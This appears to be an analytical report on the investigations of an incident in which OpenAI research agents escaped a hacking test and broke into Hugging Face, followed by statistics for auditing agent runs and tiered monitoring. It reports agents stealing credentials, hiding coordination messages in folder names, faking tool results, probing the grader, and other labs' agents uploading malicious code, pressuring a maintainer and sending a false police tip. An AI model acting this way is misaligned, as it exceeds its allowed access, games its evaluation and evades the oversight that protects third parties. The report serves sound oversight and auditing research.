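The agents ran much of their campaign through a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Hugging Face retrieved some of the sandbox's logs while shutting the agents out. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), whose summary Schneier quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions from these logs, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces, but Hugging Face deciphered most of it with the help of AI models.

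Hugging Face then matched these actions with its own platform logs. This was a valuable check because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have edited its logs. To fake a command that has a matching entry in Hugging Face's log, they would have had to falsify both logs. The check is weaker for commands that never reached Hugging Face.

The figure of 17,600 is a minimum, because an agent that reached Hugging Face by another route left no record in the sandbox's logs. OpenAI found, for example, that one agent had relayed a download through the company's own software store. The figure also includes many actions from before the break-in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the daily totals were 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The first two days account for 28% of the actions, but the agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production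 systems until the third. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the activity inside Hugging Face about two and a half.

Hugging Face's timeline mostly refers to "the agent", in the singular. That may only be a convention, but if hundreds of agents send commands through one sandbox, it may be hard to tell from the sandbox's logs how many there are.

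OpenAI had the widest range of records. It could follow the agents' behavior from training runs in the spring to the takeover of parts of its own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

METR's records were far less varied, but it could study them in depth. It used the transcripts and the message board to find out how agents reasoned and worked together, and relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

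Both outside groups also had trouble getting AI models to help them. When Hugging Face submitted the attack logs to commercial models, the requests were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs in-house. METR ran into similar filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation.

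### How two investigations became one

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack without realising it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no evidence yet linking it to Hugging Face.

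Files that agents had stored in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, linked OpenAI to the attack. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials in these files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility when it asked for the credentials to be revoked.

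Hugging Face then reported two more matches in its evidence, the network name of OpenAI's software store and the same account at Organization 1.

Some of the matches are stronger evidence than others. Two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen credential, especially if someone has posted it publicly, and OpenAI says only that the credentials made a connection possible. The storage account has a similar weakness, since its login details were already public when the agents found them. The network name is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI server. All three are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

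Companies that suspect the same attacker could compare credentials sooner by exchanging hashes of them. Each would learn which credentials they shared without revealing the rest.

### Putting the message board back together

OpenAI copied the relevant part of its software store on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, because the agents had used a part of the store that also kept a trace of many ordinary requests. About 1.2 million of the names began with "zz", the prefix that agents used to mark their messages. METR believes the agents chose it because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so their messages appeared first.

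METR based its analysis only on the "zz" entries, but it checked a random sample of the others with help from an OpenAI researcher. Most of the sample seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on security tasks, and none looked like deliberate messages. The check matters because searching for a known prefix finds only the agents that used it.

Most of the 1.2 million entries weren't messages in the ordinary sense. A folder name can hold only a short text, so agents who wanted to share a file had to cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR's analysis software put the pieces back together much as a person would:

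1. It grouped entries whose labels suggested that they belonged together, such as "notes 1 of 3", "notes 2 of 3" and "notes 3 of 3".
2. It sorted each group by number.
3. It removed the labels and joined the remaining text.
4. It tried to open the result as various types of file, such as a compressed archive, a program or plain text.

If the result opened properly, METR counted the file as decoded. If it had clear signs of being a file but wouldn't open, or if pieces were missing from an otherwise consistent series, METR counted it as incomplete or corrupted. Some labels also gave the expected number of pieces, which in the vast majority of cases matched the number METR had found.

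| Result | Files | Entries | Entries per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | 4,489 | 619,366 | 138 |
| Incomplete or corrupted | 1,366 | 428,803 | 314 |
| Total | 5,855 | 1,048,169 | 179 |

METR recovered 77% of the files it identified, but these contained only 59% of the pieces. The incomplete files were, on average, more than twice as long as the recovered ones. This would be expected if pieces went missing at random, because a file split into 300 pieces is more likely to lose one than a file split into 100. An investigator who studied only the decoded files would therefore see too few large ones. Decoding a file is much quicker than understanding it, and METR's staff ran or inspected only a small share of the files they decoded.

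Along with the files, METR identified about 63,000 messages. It believes the entries it couldn't classify contain a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which brings the total to over 70,000. Counting all 1.2 million original entries as separate messages would distort any account of what the agents were doing. One large archive would count for more than a thousand short requests for help, and file sharing would seem to be almost the only activity on the board.

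The agents might have changed the board before OpenAI copied it. METR found agents trying to delete or edit messages but none that succeeded. However, agents had gained administrator access to the store by 19 July, the day before the copy. METR considers significant changes unlikely but can't rule them out because it had no transcripts from that day.

### Tracing messages to writers and readers

The messages were hard to understand by themselves because they were strings of abbreviations, task numbers and code names, and many required knowledge that only agents working on similar tasks would have. METR therefore looked for each message in the transcripts. The transcript of the agent that wrote it usually contained the reasoning behind it, and the transcripts of the agents that read it showed whether it had changed what they did.

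METR's staff at first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant the first phase of some large project. Only on their third visit did they learn that it was the name of an agent. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, so they had failed to recognise one of the main organisers.

Tracing also helped to establish who had written each message. Anyone who could post on the board could use any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but only 19 agents posted keys, and they signed 429 messages by the end of that day. Investigators needed the transcripts to attribute the rest. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

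One chain of events that METR pieced together leads to the stolen credentials. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, an agent found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset related to its task, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. At about 09:40 the next day, another agent found some that worked and posted them. Its reasoning mentioned an urgent need to report to a third agent, which METR infers had probably given it the assignment. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it. When the third agent read this post, it abandoned a different project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. The share of active agents taking part soon rose from about 20% to over 90%.

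Neither the board nor any single transcript would have been enough to establish this sequence. The board contained the posts but not the reasons for them, and each transcript contained only what one agent had seen.

To trace messages on a larger scale, METR had an AI model read every transcript in sections. For each section, the model listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. Software then matched the two lists across transcripts. The model also rated how much each message had changed its reader's behavior, from 1 to 5. In some of its analyses, METR squared these ratings and added them up, so a message read by three agents and rated 5, 3 and 1 scored 25 + 9 + 1 = 35. This measures influence better than a plain count, which would give the same weight to a message that redirected the whole group and one that nobody acted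 on.

This method found about 110,000 apparently different messages, many more than the board contained. METR estimates that 2 to 10% were duplicates, but it thinks a larger share were messages that agents had tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. Those failed attempts appear in the transcripts but not on the board. The method also started from the transcripts, so it couldn't reveal that a transcript was missing. The slower search for 100 random messages could reveal this because it started from the board.

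### Recovering the times of actions

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running a command that displays it or receiving a web page with the time attached. In many cases the agents could see the time only because they had internet access they weren't supposed to have.

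Between two such sightings, METR assumed that every step in the transcript took equally long:

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times of the two sightings, n₁ and n₂ are their positions in the transcript, and n is the position of the action. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240. An action at step 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:02:30. But if step 205 was a program that ran for eight minutes, the action took place shortly after 10:08, about six minutes later than the estimate.

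Actions before the first sighting or after the last are harder to date. If at least four nearby sightings fitted a steady pace, METR extended that pace to cover these actions. Otherwise, it used the approximate start or end time of the run. In some transcripts, it could also use the time the agent's first post appeared on the board.

To test the method, METR removed one sighting at a time, estimated its time from the others, and compared the estimate with the time the agent had seen. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

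These results probably overstate the method's accuracy for a typical action, because the test can measure errors only where an agent saw a clock, and those points tend to be close together. Suppose a run lasts ten hours, and the agent sees a clock 60 times in the first hour and once at the very end. Almost every test case comes from the first hour and has another sighting about a minute away on each side. Most of the actions that need a time may be in the other nine hours, where there are almost no test cases. METR also left out cases that had no sighting on one side or none close enough, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy at the beginnings and ends of runs. Removing all the sightings from a whole hour at once would have been a harder and more informative test.

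METR acknowledges the problem and did a second check that partly avoids it. It asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten at which the agent had seen a clock and ten in between. The clock times were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates in between to within a few minutes. This evidence is more independent because the exact times came from OpenAI's records, not from the transcripts. But ten estimates is a very small sample, and if one in five of all estimates were badly wrong, there would still be about an 11% chance of picking ten good ones.

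Errors of a few minutes in METR's estimated times make little difference to its charts of activity per hour, but they can change which of two agents appears to have acted first. For example, METR found three agents that seemed to have faked tool results somewhat earlier than the agent whose method later spread across the board. It couldn't tell whether the other agents had ignored these first successes or whether its estimated times were wrong.

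### The terms of METR's access

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free API credits. The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and spoke to nine of them in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve any from OpenAI's systems themselves.

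OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

| Restriction | Conclusion it limits |
|---|---|
| The investigation ended at 13 July and had almost no records from before 7 July | When the behavior began, and how agents later took over parts of OpenAI's own systems |
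| The questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes | Whether OpenAI acted responsibly |
| The questions excluded the model's training and other incidents | What caused the behavior, and how common it is |
| OpenAI selected and supplied the data | Whether it held other relevant records |
| METR couldn't run the research model | Whether the model would do the same, or worse, in other situations |
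| OpenAI could redact the report | How well readers can check METR's claims against the evidence |

OpenAI gave reasons for some of these restrictions. It said it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It also said its own researchers could no longer use the research model. The redactions covered details such as how often containers reset and the size of the agents' budgets. METR had collected more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to quote only 30 and had it paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

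The selection of data was probably the greatest risk to the investigation, and it almost did serious damage. OpenAI searched for signs of the break-in and supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. The records therefore probably left out agents that had used the board without attacking Hugging Face, and attackers whose transcripts didn't match the search terms. On 3 August, METR told OpenAI that it could go ahead with these records as long as its report described the gaps, and OpenAI initially chose that option.

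After the second visit, both found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI offered more. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time a simple rule selected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the address of the message board followed by "zz". Outsiders can understand such a rule, and METR could test the result by tracing messages. METR learned only from these transcripts that agents had successfully faked tool results.

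METR defends the arrangement in its report, saying that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. It admits that these concerns affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data on request, and considers the investigation an excellent precedent.

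The argument has some merit. No law appears to have required OpenAI to give METR access, and without OpenAI's cooperation the public would know much less about how the agents worked together. The report also includes much that embarrasses OpenAI. But readers can't tell which passages METR softened or left out, and an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The report is therefore more reliable on what the agents did, where METR could check the records, than on how much blame OpenAI deserves, which METR had agreed not to examine.

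### What the three accounts support together

Agreement between the accounts is stronger evidence when they rest on separate records. METR got its data from OpenAI, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's findings, so those two accounts could share an error. Hugging Face's logs are a better check on both, although Hugging Face relied on OpenAI for its account of how the agents left OpenAI's test environment.

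| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test | All three accounts |
| The agents were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July | All three accounts |
| Activity peaked on 11 July | Hugging Face's count of actions and METR's count of messages |
| An unreleased research model did most of the work | OpenAI and METR, both using OpenAI's records |
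| About 700 agents took part | METR's analysis of OpenAI's transcripts |
| Agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored | METR's analysis of the agents' reasoning |
| The only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's staff missed the significance of earlier warnings | OpenAI |

Two independent sets of records place the peak of activity on 11 July. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions that day and about half as many the next. METR found that the message board was busiest on 11 July and that a large share of the agents stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on 12 July. The totals can't be compared, because Hugging Face counted commands and METR counted messages.

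The accounts differ in some details. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, but METR says the agent found two that worked. The other 12 may have expired, or METR's analysis may have missed some, but neither account explains the difference.

The disagreement over motive is more important. Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. METR thinks most of them were more interested in how the test was scored. According to METR, agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the secret text that would prove they had solved their tasks. They didn't just submit it, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the belief gave them a reason to look for information about the grader.

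To measure the agents' motives, METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour in which the most agents joined the attack. The models classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. They classified the scoring system as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or runs as the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent's stated reason may not be its real one. The agents' behavior is more convincing evidence, because an agent that can already calculate the answer has less reason to steal it.

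Hugging Face's interpretation was reasonable given its records, because an agent that copies files about the test leaves the same commands in a log whether it is looking for the solutions or the scoring rules. All three accounts support the broader conclusion that the agents were trying to do well on the test and had no particular grievance against Hugging Face.

Claims that something didn't happen often depend on one group's records. Only Hugging Face could check whether the agents had tampered with its public models, and it found no evidence that they had. Only METR reports searching the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found between three and six that considered it, but none that tried. Either claim could be wrong if the investigators missed a transcript or read one carelessly.

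The account of OpenAI's own conduct, including its response to the alert on 27 June, has the least outside support. Hugging Face had no records that could confirm the account, and METR could not investigate that conduct under its terms.

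## How many runs must be checked at random?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew roughly when it had happened and which test the agents were taking. An auditor of routine runs has no such lead and can rarely read every run closely. Auditors usually read a random sample instead, and the number of runs they need depends mainly on how rare bad runs are.

### The chance of finding at least one bad run

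Suppose that in 1% of a company's runs, the agent breaks a rule the auditor cares about. A run picked at random is then good with a probability of 0.99. Two are both good with a probability of 0.99², and a hundred are all good with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An auditor who checks 100 runs therefore has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad one. If a share p of all runs is bad and the auditor checks n of them, the detection probability is

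1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of bad runs | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run, an auditor needs to check about 3/p runs at random, where p is the fraction of runs that are bad. An auditor who finds none in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would contain no bad runs at most one time in twenty. This assurance is modest, because a company with a million runs a day could still have up to 10,000 bad ones every day.

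A report of zero findings therefore means little without the number of runs. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. The rate of such hacking in similar runs could be as high as 1% if the scan covered 300 runs, or 0.001% if it covered 300,000.

These formulas assume that the sample is a small part of a very large set. In a finite set of N runs with D bad ones, the detection probability is

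1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If D is small, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴰ, because each bad run has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The finite version matters most for very rare events. If one run in 1,000 is bad, the auditor has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

### When the check misses bad runs

So far, the auditor has recognised every bad run in the sample. Real checks miss some, and the share they recognise is their sensitivity, s. A randomly picked run now leads to a finding only if it is bad and the check recognises it, so p × s replaces p:

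1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

With a sensitivity of 50%, the auditor needs twice as many runs, about 600 for a bad-run rate of 1%. If n runs are checked with sensitivity s and all appear clean, the upper bound on the rate is 3/(n × s), so 300 clean runs would give an upper bound of 2%.

A larger sample can make up for a check that misses bad runs at random, but not for one that always misses a certain kind. If a monitor never detects data hidden in folder names, it will miss that trick however many runs it checks. Running the same monitor twice over the same transcripts won't help much either. It is also hard to estimate s from past findings, because they leave out the bad runs that the check missed.

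### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its transcripts much more thoroughly. It began on 23 July with cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents and the six runs involved.

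Anthropic relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which AI searches the transcripts, because no team of people could have read all 141,006 in two days. The affected runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work by the model.

It had good reason not to sample. The table gives the chance that a random sample of the same 141,006 runs would have included the affected ones, assuming the auditor recognised every bad run. Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package, the incident that most worries Anthropic, occurred in a single run.

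| Sample size | At least one affected run | The Mythos 5 run | All three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 39% | 13% |
| 137,400 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 95% |

By checking a random sample of 55,400 runs, Anthropic would probably have discovered the problem, but most likely not all three victims. For a 95% chance of including every incident, it would have had to check 97% of the runs, and checking all of them would have taken little more work.

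Checking every run eliminates sampling error, but a search can fail in other ways. The first is an incomplete list of runs, which is why the July search missed the fourth incident. A random sample from an incomplete list has the same weakness, however large it is. It would have been wrong to report six in 141,006 runs as the rate for all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, because nobody had yet checked the rest.

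The second is a filter that discards bad runs. The wider search that followed had two stages, and Anthropic could find a bad run only if it passed both. If each stage independently caught 90% of bad runs, the search would catch 81%. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and excluded about 472 million of 481 million transcripts. Those would have included the transcript of any run in which an agent did damage without leaving a recognisable address.

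Anthropic could check a random sample of the discarded transcripts. A small sample can show that a filter is badly broken, but it can't rule out a fifth incident. If 3,000 transcripts turned out clean, the limit of 3/n would be 0.1%, which still allows for about 472,000 bad runs. To lower the limit to 100 bad runs, Anthropic would need a clean sample of about 14 million.

The third is a narrow definition of a bad run. The wide search found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins, but in October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of lesser misbehavior, including cases where Claude submitted real forms on websites or worked around a restriction to reach data. These lesser cases came from the transcript review that started in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into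 government websites*.

One of them was a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The police department said publicly that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the department as calling the delay unacceptable. A search of hacking tests for break-ins was unlikely to find an invented witness statement. The count of six bad runs covers only break-ins, and a broader definition of a bad run would give a higher number.

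### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a much higher rate of bad runs that same month. It was testing seven models' ability to break into simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

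With 10 bad runs in 122, a random sample of 30 has a 94.8% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 31 has a 95.3% chance. The simpler formula for a very large set gives a sample size of 36 for a 95% chance.

AISI discovered the problem through a security alert, not a sample. On 28 July its security staff were alerted to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They checked the agent's activity and found the malicious code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 using automated scanning and expert reading. A sample of 30 would have been enough to reveal the problem, but on average it would have contained only two or three of the ten bad runs. AISI needed to find all ten because it had people to warn.

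The rate of 8% is a poor guide to future tests. If the runs had been independent, 10 in 122 would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 4.5% to 14%. They weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A mistake in AISI's task prompt for some runs also led the agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. Another batch of 122 might have no bad runs or 30. None of this changes the chance that a random sample from the original batch would have included a bad run, since that depends only on the draw.

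Judging from the two reviews, a company should search every run when each bad one may have a victim, or when bad runs are so rare that a useful sample would include most of the set. Sampling is better when the company wants to estimate how common a known kind of misbehavior is, or when each check is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost about $300 in API credits per transcript. At that price, a sample of 55,400 would cost about $17 million, though a search for break-ins needs far less analysis.

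Most large developers should probably search every run with a cheap automated tool and carefully read a few hundred runs chosen at random from those the tool didn't flag.

### Checking risky runs more often

An auditor who knows that some runs are riskier than others can improve on a plain random sample by dividing the runs into groups, called strata, and sampling each group at its own rate.

Nine of the ten bad runs in AISI's set came from Claude Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A random sample of 11 Mythos 5 runs would have had a 95% chance of including a bad one, while a sample from all 122 runs would have needed 31 runs for the same chance.

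| Model | Runs | Bad runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Nobody knew these rates beforehand, and an auditor who checked only Mythos 5 would have missed the bad run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Every stratum therefore needs some chance of selection, even a small one.

Unequal sampling also distorts the raw count, because risky runs make up a larger share of the sample than of all runs. The auditor corrects for this by weighting each finding by 1 divided by the run's chance of selection. If the auditor checked one run in four in a stratum, each bad run found there counts as four. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this estimate in 1952.

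Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a month, and in 2,000 of them the agent can change live servers. The auditor can read 1,000 runs, and takes 500 from those 2,000 and 500 from the other 98,000.

| Stratum | Runs | Checked | Chance of selection | Weight | Bad runs found | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change live servers | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| All others | 98,000 | 500 | 0.51% | 196 | 1 | 196 |
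| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | | 6 | 216 |

The weighted estimate is 216 bad runs, or about 0.2%. Without the weights, the auditor would have estimated 600 bad runs in the whole set from 6 in 1,000, nearly three times as many.

If 20 of the 2,000 risky runs are bad, this design has a 99.7% chance of including at least one of them. A plain random sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about 20 risky runs and have an 18% chance of including a bad one. However, this design gives only a very rough estimate for the other stratum. One bad run found there accounts for 196 of the 216 estimated bad runs, and the true number of bad runs in that stratum could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to about 1,090.

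Anthropic used weighting of this kind when it looked for early signs of Mythos 5's behavior in training, to estimate how often the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It sampled training episodes from families of tasks, had them graded, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. The behavior occurred in about 0.025% of all training episodes, mostly in certain tasks that involved using a computer or a website. In those tasks, the rate was about 0.65% early in training. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, an auditor would need to check about 12,000 random episodes at the first rate and about 460 at the second.

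An auditor can also select each run with a probability proportional to the harm it could do. If an agent that only drafts text has a harm score of 1, one that edits files might score 10 and one that changes live servers 100. The auditor could then select their runs at rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and weight each finding by one divided by its selection rate, giving weights of 1,000, 100 and 10. The scores are guesses, but a bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, as long as the auditor calculates the weights from the actual selection rates.

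Proportional sampling is safer than checking only the riskiest runs, because the scores may be wrong and because a group of runs that nobody ever checks is a good place to hide something. Checking only the riskiest runs would be better if the auditor trusted the scores and the only aim were to catch as much harm as possible this month.

### Drawing the sample

All of these calculations require a random sample, in which every run has a known chance of selection. METR could not have used the first transcripts it got from OpenAI to estimate how common the behavior was, because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in.

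The sample must also be unpredictable. If an auditor reads every hundredth run, the operator can take extra care with those runs. The auditor must also draw the sample after the operator has committed to a final version of the records, for instance by giving a hash of them to an outside party. Otherwise the operator could learn which runs the auditor wants and edit those transcripts before handing them over.

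If neither side trusts the other to draw fairly, they can do it together:

1. The operator gives the auditor a numbered list of all runs, with a hash of each record.
2. The auditor compares the length of the list with a separate record, such as bills for computing time.
3. Each side picks a long random number and gives the other a hash of it.
4. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
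5. Software joins the two numbers to each run's number, hashes the result, and selects the runs with the lowest hashes.

Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's. A side that dislikes the outcome could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed audit. The second step matters as much as the randomness, because a run that isn't on the list can't be drawn.

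If the record of a selected run is missing, the auditor shouldn't replace it with another run, because records of bad runs may be more likely to go missing. Suppose an auditor draws 300 runs, 12 records are missing, and the other 288 are clean. If all 12 missing runs were bad, the rate in the sample would be 4%, whereas 300 clean runs would have indicated an overall rate below 1%. In this case, the missing records add more uncertainty than the sample size does.

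Auditing is easier when auditors can fetch the records themselves, which METR could not do at OpenAI. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. An auditor with such access could draw a sample without telling the people who produced the runs.

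### Does the threat of an audit change behavior?

Audits can also prevent violations, if the party under audit expects to be caught. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. In its simplest form, a company gains g by breaking a rule and pays a penalty L if an auditor catches it. The auditor checks with probability q and recognises a violation with sensitivity s. A company that cares only about money complies when

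q × s × L > g

Suppose a company would save $2 million by not logging some of its agents' runs, the penalty is $50 million, and an auditor would notice the gap 80% of the time. The company then has a financial reason to comply if the chance of an audit is above 5%. Frequent audits can't make up for a penalty smaller than the savings. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. If the fine were the only consequence, a company that could gain $2 million from one violation would not be deterred even if it were certain to be audited and caught. In practice, the company would also risk lawsuits and lost customers.

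If the company always complies, audits cost money and find nothing, so the auditor is tempted to stop. The company then has a reason to cheat again. In the standard solution, both sides behave somewhat randomly and some violations continue. In 1966, in work on arms control, the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it. This supports fixing the audit rate in a law or contract, while keeping the choice of runs secret until the draw.

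The model fits an AI company reasonably well because a company has money and a reputation to lose, will still exist when the penalty arrives, and employs people to work out whether a risk is worth taking.

It is much less clear that the model fits an AI agent. The agent's run is usually over before anyone audits it, and there may be no penalty that affects it as a fine affects a company. It may not weigh distant consequences at all. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. If an explicit instruction loses that much of its effect in three turns, the prospect of an audit next month probably has little effect.

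An agent that expects an audit may try to get round it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a grader to read their transcripts, and many of them looked for information about the grader instead of giving up on cheating. Some evidence also suggests that models are more guarded when they expect a reader. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't see.

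Developers could create something like a penalty by training models on the results of audits, but the models might learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behavior. Because of this risk, Anthropic modified the monitor it built for its training environments so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. For now, it is safer to use audits of agents to find bad runs and fix their causes, and to apply the penalties to the companies that run the agents.

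## Which runs get a closer check, and can AI systems do the reading?

Nobody has the resources to study every run as closely as METR studied the attack on Hugging Face. With tiered verification, a company can still check every run by starting with a very quick test and looking more closely only at the runs that seem suspicious.

### What each tier does

| Tier | Runs it covers | What it checks | What it passes on |
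|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | All | Fixed rules, such as whether the log is complete and whether the agent used a credential outside its task | The run's identifier, the rule and the step that broke it |
| AI reader | Those that the automatic checks flag | Whether the suspicious steps still look wrong in context | The exact steps, an explanation and a severity rating |
| Human reviewer | Those that the AI reader can't clear | Whether the transcript supports the explanation, and whether anyone may have come to harm | A decision to close the case, fix a fault, or pause the work and preserve the records |
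| Forensic team | A few serious cases | What happened, according to every surviving record, sometimes with a re-execution of the run | A timeline, the causes and a list of people to warn |

The automatic checks don't require interpreting what the agent did. Software can verify a hash chain, detect a missing closing entry or compare the agent's log with the storage service's. Tripwires are especially useful. If a company leaves a fake password where an agent might find it, almost any use of the password signals a real problem, because no legitimate task requires it. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this general kind to its research systems.

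The circumstances of a run can also justify a closer check. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the attack, had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A rule that sent long runs on unsolved tasks to an AI reader would have picked out many of these agents, even if nobody had anticipated that agents would use a message board.

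METR's searches are a good example of what an AI reader should pass on to a human reviewer. METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as attempts to deceive humans. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant steps, explained what was happening in them and rated each from 1 to 5, with a reason. Without the listed steps, a reviewer would have to reread the transcript to check the model's explanation or rating.

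### An example with 100,000 runs

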